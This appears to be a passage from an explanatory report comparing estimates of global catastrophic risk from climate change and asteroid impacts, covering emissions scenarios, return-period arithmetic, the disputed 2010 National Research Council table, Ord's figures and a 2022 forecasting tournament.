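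Economists and ecologists also differ in how they expect people to adapt. Economists have seen people replace scarce goods, move to better jobs and invent new technology, and they expect this to continue. Ecologists have seen populations crash when conditions changed too quickly. Both groups are generalising from cases they know well, and neither has observed an industrial civilisation in a world 4°C warmer.

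Experts may also view the same loss differently depending on whether they expect economic growth to continue. If output grows by 2% a year, it quadruples in 70 years, and a 5% loss would still leave it at 3.8 times today's level. An economist who trusts the growth forecast can therefore accept that climate change is very costly and still expect future generations to be richer, but this will not reassure someone who thinks warming could stop the growth.

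Economists' estimates may have risen since 1994. In 2021 Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan surveyed 738 economists who had published on climate change. The economists expected damage to reach about 5% of world output a year by 2075 if warming continued at its current pace. That is more than double the 1994 median for 3°C of warming, but the questions and the groups surveyed were different. The 2021 figure is also an estimate of expected damage, which is a poor guide to the chance of much worse damage.

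### The dispute over catastrophe

Luke Kemp and others argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They proposed a research programme on mass deaths, extinctions and how one crisis could set off others, such as a failed harvest that leads to war. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Baum (2024) quotes these definitions in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*.

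These definitions differ widely. The median IPCC author gave "extreme" climate change a 50% chance, but a quarter of humanity is about 2 billion people, over 20 times Bressler's total for the century. If warming causes a global catastrophe, most of the deaths will probably come from famine, war and social breakdown, which the standard estimates leave out.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists should not overstate catastrophic risks either. In their view, researchers had already given extreme scenarios too much attention by relying on a very high emissions path that is no longer plausible. They also warned that a focus on catastrophe could do harm, for example by making young people despair. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic outcomes are neglected, plausible and safe to study. They argued that even moderate emissions could lead to high warming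 if the climate responds more strongly than expected.

Both sides can be right about neglect, because they are describing different research. Many studies have used the highest emissions path to model crops, rainfall or sea level, but very few have examined whether the resulting losses could kill billions of people. Running the same crop models more times would not fill that gap, and neither would dropping the high emissions path.

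Baum argues that earlier researchers, including some who were worried about climate change, understated the case for treating it as a global catastrophic risk. A risk belongs in that category if there is some chance, above a trivial level, that its severity will exceed a threshold. More uncertainty about the severity usually makes this more likely. Suppose an analyst expects warming to kill 5% of humanity and sets the threshold at 25%. If the estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 0.003%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 2.3%, and with 20 points, it is 16%. (A normal distribution wrongly allows for negative deaths, but this makes little difference to the argument.)

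Baum concludes that analysts should treat a poorly understood danger as a global catastrophic risk until they can show that it would cross the threshold only in very rare cases. Some existing definitions do the opposite. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord found it hard to see how heat stress could cause one even with 20°C of warming, because people could still survive on some coasts and at high altitudes. Baum objects that people might not survive even where it is possible. The habitable land might have poor soil or too little rain, for example.

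This objection is convincing, although Baum reads Ord's definition very strictly, as if the slightest chance of recovery would rule out an existential catastrophe. The argument from uncertainty is weaker. As Baum acknowledges, it works only if analysts become more uncertain about how bad the outcome could be, not just how mild. The width of the distribution also needs to be justified, because an analyst who knows almost nothing about a danger can assign it a very wide distribution, and by this rule almost any unfamiliar danger would qualify. Such ignorance may be a sensible reason to investigate a danger, but it is poor evidence that the risk is large. Baum does not estimate the size of the risk from climate change.

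A comparison with nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, makes a stronger case. Beard, who also co-wrote the review of elicitation methods, led a 2021 paper that found a clear and credible way for nuclear winter to cause catastrophe, but none for climate change. Baum shows that the evidence on nuclear winter was less solid than this implies. The early estimate of up to 35°C of cooling came from a very simple model, and later models gave about 10°C. The original claim that farming would collapse relied on a private communication with two people. Researchers have since modelled crop losses, but hardly anyone has studied how economies and governments would respond. The same gap exists for climate change and, as Baum argued earlier, for asteroid impacts.

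### Where agreement breaks down

The chance that climate change causes a global catastrophe is the sum, over every level of warming, of

chance of that warming × chance of a catastrophe if it happens

Suppose two experts agree that warming above 4°C would cause a catastrophe one time in ten, but one gives that warming a 5% chance and the other 15%. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 0.5% and 1.5%, a factor of three apart. Now suppose both give the warming a 10% chance, but one thinks it would cause a catastrophe one time in a hundred and the other one time in two. Their estimates are then 0.1% and 5%, a factor of 50 apart. These numbers are invented, but published opinions about the consequences of a given temperature do vary this much.

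Experts now agree more closely on the chance of very high warming, since the highest emissions paths no longer look plausible. Climate Action Tracker's range for warming under current policies ends at 3.4°C. The remaining uncertainty is about climate sensitivity and future policy, since governments could abandon their current policies.

Tipping points could make a given amount of warming more dangerous. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if temperatures stop rising. An ice sheet, for example, loses height as it melts, which exposes its surface to warmer air and speeds up the melting. Crossing some tipping points would add to the warming, as thawing permafrost does when it releases carbon dioxide and methane. Crossing others would change the weather or sea level without raising the global temperature.

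Specialists widely accept that such thresholds exist but can't place them precisely. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and others estimated the temperatures from the published research:

| Part of the climate system | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2–6°C |
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | 1.4–8°C |

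Current policies would warm the planet past the best estimate of Greenland's threshold and into the estimated range for the other two. Climate Action Tracker warns that even 1.5°C of warming, combined with deforestation, could push the Amazon towards savannah. But crossing a threshold would not necessarily bring immediate disaster, since an ice sheet takes centuries or longer to melt. A 2015 review that Baum cites also found it unlikely that thawing permafrost would cause rapid warming. Tipping points therefore make severe harm more plausible, but they do not show that it would amount to a global catastrophe.

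Experts disagree most about how societies would respond. The writer Mark Lynas, who led the 2021 count of climate papers, thinks a "full-scale global collapse of human societies" is probable at 4°C but human extinction is unlikely even at 5°C. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman call warming above 6°C "an indisputable global catastrophe". In a 2008 book on catastrophic risks, the climate scientists David Frame and Myles Allen described climate change as "tough, but endurable". Baum quotes all of these opinions. None of them comes from a model that anyone has tested on a comparable event.

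Baum suggests that the slow pace of climate change could make it either less harmful or more harmful, and does not choose between the two. People have decades to move, build sea walls and breed crops that tolerate heat, whereas survivors of an asteroid impact would have only as long as their food lasted. But a slow danger may never seem urgent enough to act on.

Attempts to adapt could also create new dangers. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a war then stopped the spraying, the warming it had suppressed would return quickly. Two experts who agreed about every event in this sequence could still report very different risks from climate change if one attributed the resulting deaths to climate change and the other to the war. Baum suggests that it may be more useful to treat climate change as a factor that makes other catastrophes more likely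 than as a separate catastrophe.

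## How time horizons change the estimates

The same evidence can give very different risk estimates for different periods. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2026) calculates that if governments kept their 2025 climate policies and added no new ones, the chance of more than 4°C of warming would be just under 5% in 2100 but about 25% by 2150.

### The periods that specialists use

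Astronomers can calculate the date on which a known asteroid might hit Earth. For 2024 YR4, the only possible date was 22 December 2032. The monitoring systems cover about the next century, and Sentry can find possible impacts with odds as low as a few in 10 million, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online*. For undiscovered objects, specialists give a return period, the average time between impacts, which can be millions of years.

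Orbits become harder to predict the further ahead astronomers look, according to UNLV's *Impactor threat diagram*. But Farnocchia and others have extended the search to 1,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km wide. They concluded that Earth is probably safe from the known ones for that long, according to the Space.com article *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)*.

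Climate change causes harm over a long period rather than on a single date. It is already killing people, and ice sheets will keep melting for centuries after 2100, when most projections end. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, point out that the usual end date of 2100 gets closer with each new round of modelling. They ask modelling centres to continue every run to at least 2150, and at least two runs to 2500, so that researchers can study slow changes such as sea-level rise.

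### From a return period to a probability

If impacts happen at random with an average interval of R years, the chance of at least one in the next T years is

p = 1 − exp(−T/R)

We can see why by dividing the T years into n short intervals. The chance of an impact in each interval is about T/(nR), so the chance of no impact in any of them is about (1 − T/(nR))ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−T/R).

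The American law behind the RAND study asked for an assessment of the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues give rounded return periods for three sizes of object, which convert as follows:

| Width | Return period | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 100 years | 26% | 63% |
| 300 metres | 100,000 years | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 3 km | 10 million years | 0.0003% | 0.001% |

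A "once in 100 years" impact is far from certain in any given century, because some centuries have several and others have none. When the average interval between impacts (R) is much longer than the period considered (T), the probability of at least one impact is almost exactly T/R. For a 3-km object, that is 3 in a million over 30 years and 1 in 100,000 over a century. A long gap since the last impact doesn't make another more likely.

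These figures treat every object as if nobody had looked for it. If analysts leave out the asteroids that astronomers have already cleared, the formula becomes

p = 1 − exp(−uT/R)

where u is the share of the impact rate that comes from objects nobody has found. For 3-km objects, that now means mainly comets. With u at 1%, the upper limit that Willis and colleagues give for comets, the chance of a 3-km impact this century falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. With u at 25%, close to Morrison and colleagues' limit, it is 1 in 400,000.

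The return period of 10 million years is still correct as a long-run average. Over that time, orbits change and new asteroids drift in from the main belt, so today's catalogue can't be used to predict impacts. But converting the return period directly into a risk for the next 30 years gives a figure that is much too high.

### Estimates that depend on human choices

People can change whether an asteroid will hit only by trying to deflect it. Their other choices affect only how many people are in the way. If an asteroid were otherwise certain to hit, a deflection mission with an 80% chance of success would reduce the probability of impact from 100% to 20%. Willis and colleagues expect that such a mission would need many years of warning.

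Future warming depends on human choices from the start. The chance that it exceeds some level is the sum, over every possible emissions path, of

chance of that path × chance of exceeding the level on that path

Climate modellers usually estimate only the second factor, which is conditional. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give probabilities for their paths because this would take subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. They require only that each path be plausible, meaning its likelihood is not negligible, and acknowledge that plausibility is subjective too.

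The emissions paths leave out the damage that warming would do to economies and farming. Other researchers will estimate that damage from the climate results, so including it from the start would count it twice. The omission matters most for the highest path, which assumes that a much hotter world could keep emitting greenhouse gases as if the heat had done no harm.

### The dispute over the highest path

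Climate modellers have used four families of scenarios since 2000. Hausfather ran the highest path from each through the same simple climate model, so the differences come from the emissions, not improvements in modelling. The brackets give the 5th to 95th percentiles.

| Family | IPCC assessments | Highest path | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES | Third and fourth | A1FI | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1°C) |
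| RCP | Fifth | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5°C) |
| SSP | Sixth | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| CMIP7 | Seventh | High | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |

The "8.5" in SSP5-8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. On this path, the world would emit about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with 55 billion on the new High path. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly than on that path.

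Critics doubted SSP5-8.5 long before it was retired, and part of the dispute is about its purpose. Pielke, who also took part in the argument over *Climate Endgame*, describes it as a reference scenario, which researchers use as a baseline for comparison. Hausfather responds to this kind of criticism that the highest paths were always estimates of the worst case. He thinks progress probably explains about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the world's current path, and that the other 1°C is there because SSP5-8.5 was never very likely. On that estimate, the critics were right that it was a poor forecast, but the outlook has also improved.

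Modelling centres are now using seven new scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0°C) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3°C) |
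| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7°C) |
| Low-to-negative | Warming well past 1.5°C, then large-scale removal of CO₂ | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5°C) |
| Very low | As little warming beyond 1.5°C as is plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5°C) |

Hausfather made these estimates with the simple model, and the full climate models may give different results. The seventh assessment will use the full models' results. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives 2028 or 2029 as the assessment's expected date, although governments had not agreed on a timetable when Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* appeared.

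WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming on the High path could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Temperatures on this path also keep rising after 2100, towards levels that the old extreme paths reached earlier. Studies of how 4°C of warming would affect crops or coasts may therefore still be useful, but for a later date.

An estimate can be hard to interpret without a date and an emissions path. In their summary table, Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at less than 1% but give neither. This is easy to accept if they mean the next 30 years, but it is a much stronger claim if they mean 2100. The chance on the Medium path is nearly 5%, so the overall chance could be below 1% only if the chance of emissions at least that high were about one in five or less.

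### How well past predictions have done

Astronomers usually need days to months, and occasionally years, to find out whether a newly discovered object could hit Earth. They can fully test the prediction only when an object hits. On 6 September 2026 they found an asteroid about 80 cm wide, later named 2026 RW1, six hours before it reached Earth. ESA's software used 11 observations to predict an impact at about 16:12 UTC, according to David (2026). Sky at Night Magazine's *Just hours before impact* (2026) reports that ESA's preliminary results put the impact at 16:07, off north-west Australia.

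Devillepoix (2026), in *2026 RW1 = CERNQ52*, describes how a photographer in Broome, 780 km away, tried to catch the impact by taking a long exposure of the horizon every 15 seconds. Matching the expected time and direction was a demanding test for any fireball in the images. One promising fireball appeared 20 minutes too late and 45 degrees from the expected direction, so it was a different object. A much fainter one appeared at the right time and lined up with the path that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had predicted.

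It was only the 13th asteroid that astronomers had detected before it hit. They had tracked four to impact in 2024 and none in 2025. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) attributes the difference to the statistics of small numbers, and the formula for return periods supports this. If astronomers detect two a year on average, the chance of detecting none in a given year is exp(−2), or 14%, and the chance of detecting four or more is also about 14%.

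Some predictions are never properly checked. In May 2026, ESA's software gave another small object a more than 99% chance of hitting, but bad weather and the short warning prevented any telescope from confirming it before the predicted impact, according to ESA's *Newsletter June 2026* (2026). The successful predictions were also made only a few hours or days ahead. Over decades, tiny forces such as the Yarkovsky effect matter more, and astronomers test these longer forecasts by measuring the asteroid again each time it returns.

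Climate projections take decades to test, because natural variation can hide the warming trend over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 onwards with the warming that followed, up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observations, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little.

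Some of these errors came from wrong guesses about emissions rather than wrong physics. To separate the two, the team divided the change in temperature (ΔT) by the change in heating from human activity (ΔF) and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.8 watts per square metre of extra heating, but the real figures were 0.6°C and 1.2 watts. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the model was right about how much warming a given amount of heating causes, because both pairs of figures imply 1.85°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

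This comparison is good evidence that models can predict the global temperature, but weaker evidence than 17 separate successes. Three of the projections came from a single 1988 model, run with different emissions. "Consistent" means only that the difference between projected and observed warming was within the margin of error, which is easier when the margin is wide. Several models from the 1970s were also right partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their projections too high, and left out gases other than carbon dioxide, which made them too low. The comparison covers only the modest warming up to 2017, so it can't show how well models would predict a world 3 or 4°C warmer.

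Estimates of global catastrophe from either hazard have no track record, and such events are so rare that even a century without one would hardly help anyone choose between the estimates. Partly for this reason, Willis and colleagues mostly describe how each danger could unfold and say which steps scientists understand well. They argue that comparing such different risks mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

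### Sudden and gradual harm

The probability of an event by a fixed date is a suitable measure when the event either happens or doesn't, but it can depend heavily on the date chosen. In February 2025, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was about 3% by the end of 2032 but effectively zero by the end of 2031. The probability also leaves out the size of the loss, so a 1 in 100,000 chance sounds negligible whether the event would kill a thousand people or a billion.

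Gradual harm causes a different problem, because an analyst has to choose a threshold that defines the event before estimating its probability. WHO forecasts 250,000 additional deaths a year from climate change. Willis and colleagues sort disasters by the number of deaths "within a few years". Four years at WHO's rate would bring 1 million deaths, which falls in their lowest category, "millions or fewer". A century at the same rate would bring 25 million. An analyst who accepts the forecast could therefore call tens of millions of deaths almost impossible or almost certain, depending on the counting period.

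A cutoff at 2100 also leaves out a larger share of the harm from climate change than of the harm from an asteroid impact. Most deaths from an impact would probably come within a few years. But on the Medium path, warming passes 3°C around 2110. Seas will also keep rising for centuries because of gases emitted before 2100, so an assessment that stops at 2100 includes those emissions but leaves out much of the damage they cause.

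Climate change, like an asteroid impact, can be sudden. In the dissent published by the National Academies, Boslough calls the asteroid risk above the global catastrophe threshold "primarily a climate change threat" because most of the deaths would follow from the sudden change in climate. He also notes in the National Research Council volume that the climate has changed abruptly in the past, as Greenland ice cores show.

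Analysts can avoid some of these distortions by reporting each hazard in a form that suits it. For impacts, they can give the yearly rate for each size of object and a range for the number of deaths if one hits. For climate change, they can give a range for the number of deaths per decade on a stated emissions path, which shows when the harm occurs and requires no threshold.

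## Attempts to put both hazards on one scale

Policymakers who divide one budget among several hazards may still want a direct comparison between asteroids and climate change. The best-documented attempt at one was a table in a draft of *Defending Planet Earth*, a report that 42 scientists wrote and the US National Research Council published in January 2010. The table listed expected deaths per year as 91 for asteroids and 150,000 for climate change. The steering committee removed the climate figure, and Boslough, who sat on one of the report's panels, wrote a dissent.

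### The row that the committee removed

Scientific American lists the main entries in the published table. Here they are with the missing one put back:

| Cause | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 |
| Asteroids | 91 |
| Firearms accidents | 2,500 |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 |
| Climate change (removed) | 150,000 |
| Malaria | 1 million |
| Traffic accidents | 1.2 million |
| Air pollution | 2 million |
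| HIV/AIDS | 2.1 million |
| Tobacco | 5 million |

The committee wrote in a note beneath the table that, "among other reasons", it did not think a reliable estimate of climate deaths was available. Members may not discuss how they reach such decisions, so only a few brief recollections are public. Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the committee, recalled no discussion of human-caused climate change. He had been concerned about mixing "apples–oranges" because some figures came from actual statistics and others from assumptions, some of them shaky.

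Michael A'Hearn, a panel member, remembered doubts about the predicted number of climate deaths and a separate worry that the entry would distract readers from the rest of the report. He did not think anyone had rejected human-caused climate change. He recalled the decision about whether to print the number as "a majority opinion, but not a unanimous one".

A'Hearn wanted to cut the table further, to separate events with identifiable victims, which would have excluded air pollution and possibly tobacco. Boslough objected that this rule would also exclude many asteroid deaths. About half of the 91 come from impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and most of those victims would die of hunger, cold or violence. Their death certificates would not mention an asteroid, just as death certificates today do not list climate change as the cause.

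Doubts about the evidence do not explain the committee's published table. The committee kept the entries for air pollution and tobacco, though researchers estimate those deaths in much the same way as deaths from climate change, by comparing death rates with and without the exposure. The asteroid figure is even less certain, since nobody has verified a death from an asteroid. A'Hearn's rule was at least consistent, but the committee did not adopt it.

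The fear of distraction explains the decision better. Boslough called it inappropriate to remove data to avoid political controversy. He said the committee's other reason was that climate figures were irrelevant, and he rejected that too. Of all the causes in the draft, only asteroids and climate change could suddenly affect everyone in the world, whatever their behaviour, and international cooperation could partly prevent both. Harris, who had calculated the 91 deaths, agreed with much of the dissent and thought that suppressing it would be intolerable in science. He also regretted that the dissent had drawn attention away from the report's main messages, so leaving out the figure did not prevent the distraction.

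The two numbers measure different things, however. The climate figure of 150,000 is an estimate of deaths that were already happening in 2000, while the asteroid figure of 91 is an average over impacts that may not happen for thousands of years. The asteroid figure also includes global catastrophes, which the climate figure leaves out. That omission could be large. If climate change had a 1% chance of killing 800 million people before 2100, for example, this alone would add more than 100,000 expected deaths per year.

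In 2008 Boslough and Harris presented a poster concluding that climate change was at least a thousand times as great a threat as asteroids. The two entries in the draft table differ by a factor of about 1,650. Newer inputs widen the gap. WHO forecasts 250,000 climate deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, and surveys have reduced the undiscovered share of asteroids wider than 1 km from about 15% to 5%. Catastrophic impacts account for half of Harris's figure. If the surveys cut that half by two thirds and the rest stayed the same, asteroids would cause about 60 deaths a year, and climate deaths would outnumber them by about 4,000 to 1.

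### Boslough's ratio of 40,000

Boslough also compared the chance that each hazard would cause a global catastrophe before 2100. His climate figures came from two talks at a 2009 conference. The chance was more than 20% if 4°C of warming is enough for a catastrophe, and 2% if it takes 8°C. For asteroids, he used Harris's estimate that about 30 wider than 1.5 km were still undiscovered, which gives a 0.0005% chance of one hitting this century. The 20% climate figure is 40,000 times the asteroid figure.

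The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on both thresholds:

| Warming needed | Asteroid width needed | Chances compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 1.5 km | 20% and 0.0005% | 40,000 |
| 8°C | 1.5 km | 2% and 0.0005% | 4,000 |
| 8°C | 3 km | 2% and 0% | Infinite |

Boslough paired 4°C of warming with a 1.5 km asteroid because both thresholds depend on how sensitive people and ecosystems are to changes in climate. The more sensitive they are, the lower both thresholds should be. The middle row therefore combines a threshold that assumes high sensitivity with one that assumes lower sensitivity. It still shows how much the climate threshold matters, because raising it from 4°C to 8°C reduces the ratio by a factor of ten.

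Boslough's best estimate of the asteroid risk was zero, because surveys had already ruled out an impact by any asteroid wider than 3 km. The ratio of climate risk to asteroid risk is therefore infinite, since it involves dividing by zero.

Boslough's estimate of zero is reasonable for asteroids, but it leaves out comets. With comets included, the chance of a 3-km impact this century is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 400,000. His 2% estimate for climate change is 8,000 to 200,000 times as high.

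The 2% figure is out of date. Even on the abandoned SSP5-8.5 path, Hausfather's model gives only a 5% chance of more than 6.2°C by 2100. The chance of 8°C this century must be much lower, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for it. With the higher thresholds, the comparison is between two very small and poorly known probabilities.

The calculation for 4°C and 1.5 km is easier to update. Hausfather puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2100 at just under 5% on current policies. If the number of undiscovered asteroids wider than 1.5 km has fallen by two thirds, as it has for those wider than 1 km, about 10 remain. With 74 years left in the century and 2 chances in a billion of a hit per asteroid per year, the chance that one of them hits is about 1.5 in a million. Warming of more than 4°C is then about 33,000 times as likely as an impact. This ratio is close to Boslough's only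 because both probabilities have fallen by similar factors.

This figure also leaves out comets. Harris's round number is one impact above the threshold every million years. At that rate, comets would lower the ratio to about 22,000 if they make up 1% of such impacts, and to about 2,500 if they hit a quarter as often as asteroids.

The largest uncertainty is whether 4°C of warming would cause a global catastrophe. Boslough calculates his ratio as if it certainly would. If the probability is one in ten, the ratio falls from between 2,500 and 33,000 to between 250 and 3,300, and if it is one in a hundred, to between 25 and 330. The two catastrophes are also defined differently. In Harris's model, an impact at the threshold kills 10% of humanity, while Boslough's climate threshold is a temperature with no death toll. His ratio is good evidence that 4°C of warming is far more probable than the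 impact of a 1.5-km asteroid, but it doesn't show how much more likely climate change is to kill a tenth of humanity.

### Ord's estimates for the next century

Toby Ord compared the hazards at a higher level of severity in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. He estimated the chance that each would permanently destroy humanity's potential within about 100 years as 1 in a million for asteroids and comets and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, which makes climate change a thousand times as likely to do so. Ord intended these figures as orders of magnitude and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size in opposite directions would put the ratio as low as about 110 or as high as 9,000.

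Readers can check Ord's asteroid estimate against survey data. Objects wider than 1 km hit about 1.6 times in a million years, and astronomers have yet to find about 5% of them. The chance that an undiscovered one hits in the next century is therefore about 8 in a million. Ord's figure would follow if one in eight of those impacts permanently ended humanity's prospects. That fraction may be too pessimistic, since most of these objects are only slightly wider than 1 km, but it is the assumption a critic would have to dispute.

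No similar check exists for Ord's climate estimate of 1 in 1,000. Ord doubted that heat stress alone could cause an existential catastrophe, so he presumably allowed for dangers that nobody has worked out in detail. This is sensible, but two careful people could easily choose allowances that differ by a factor of a hundred. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the ratio between the two risks comes from the climate estimate.

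Both estimates also require a judgement about whether survivors would recover. In their RAND study, Willis and colleagues report low confidence in what is known about how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilization or to extinction. They have medium confidence in what is known about how people recover from lesser catastrophes, because there are some historical cases.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

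Ord's figures are one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, tried to get better estimates by asking many people. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. The organisers recruited experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The experts may therefore have been more worried than most specialists in their fields.

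The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Each team wrote a document giving the best case for its median forecast and arguments for higher and lower ones. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations.

The organisers could not reward accuracy about the year 2100, because nobody would know the answer in time. Instead they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also guess what the other experts and superforecasters will predict, and the best guessers score highest. Hadshar, who summarised other results with the institute, reports that people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. It is unclear whether this makes the lower estimates more credible. The superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting one another,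 and they are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. They asked about natural causes as a group, leaving out natural diseases. The superforecasters' median estimates were:

| By the year | Catastrophe from natural causes | Extinction from natural causes |
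|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0026% | 0.0004% |
| 2050 | 0.015% | 0.0014% |
| 2100 | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

Natural hazards such as eruptions and impacts should be about equally likely every year, so estimates for different periods should imply the same annual risk. All three extinction estimates imply roughly 5 in 10 million per year, but the catastrophe estimates imply about 3 in a million per year up to 2030 and 6 in a million up to 2100. A factor of two is small for such rare events, but it suggests that the forecasters did not calculate all their answers from a single rate.

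Asteroids probably account for very little of the superforecasters' 0.05%. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid wider than 1 km hits Earth by 2100 is only about 0.0006%. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supervolcano erupts at most about once every 15,000 years, which means a chance of up to 0.5% by 2100. If one in ten such eruptions killed a tenth of humanity, supervolcanoes alone could account for the 0.05%.

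The tournament can't be used to compare asteroids with climate change, because the organisers did not ask for the chance of a climate catastrophe. The human causes they asked about were artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They also asked about catastrophe from any cause, and the superforecasters' median was 9.05%. Their medians for the named causes, including natural diseases, add up to about 8%. The difference of about one percentage point can't be used to estimate the risk from climate change, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

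### How far experts and forecasters converged

The first two rows below give the overall results from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers' summary. The other rows show how much the gap between the groups varied by cause.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
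| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from natural causes | 0.09% | 0.05% |

The groups differed by less than a factor of two on natural catastrophes and by nearly a factor of six on AI. Geological and astronomical records give everyone roughly the same starting point for natural hazards, while no comparable record exists for AI. Even for natural causes, some individuals disagreed with both groups. Nine of 159 participants put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. The organisers reported medians, as a geometric mean that included those answers would have been zero.

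*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People who update rationally on the same evidence should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

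By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which made it possible to test the forecasters' accuracy for the first time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

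Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risk, so it gives no reason to prefer the higher or the lower estimates for 2100. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended existing trends. The group medians were considerably more accurate than a typical individual. More questions, including one on global temperature, will have answers in 2030, but none of them will show who is right about extinction.

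### Grading the methods

The comparisons so far rest on very different methods. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates of catastrophic or existential risk, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to specific data, models or arguments. They then graded each method on four criteria: its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to small research groups and its usefulness for policy. These are the grades for the methods closest to those used for asteroids and climate change:

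| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of many people | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

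Beard and colleagues describe the grades as informal, and no method does well on all four criteria. The tournament, which took place after they wrote, resembles structured discussion because participants exchanged reasons and revised their forecasts. It would therefore probably get a better grade than Ord's estimates on every criterion except accessibility.

Boslough's ratio does not fit in a single row. The asteroid estimate adapts a well-tested model of the population and orbits of near-Earth objects. The climate estimate combines temperature models with Boslough's own assumptions about when warming becomes catastrophic. Beard and colleagues warn that scientists mostly build climate models to study less extreme outcomes, so a catastrophic result lies at the edge of what a model can represent, and researchers argue over whether it reflects a real danger or a failure of the model. Within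 the climate estimate, the high grade for adapted models applies to the temperatures but not to the assumption that 4°C or 8°C of warming would be disastrous.

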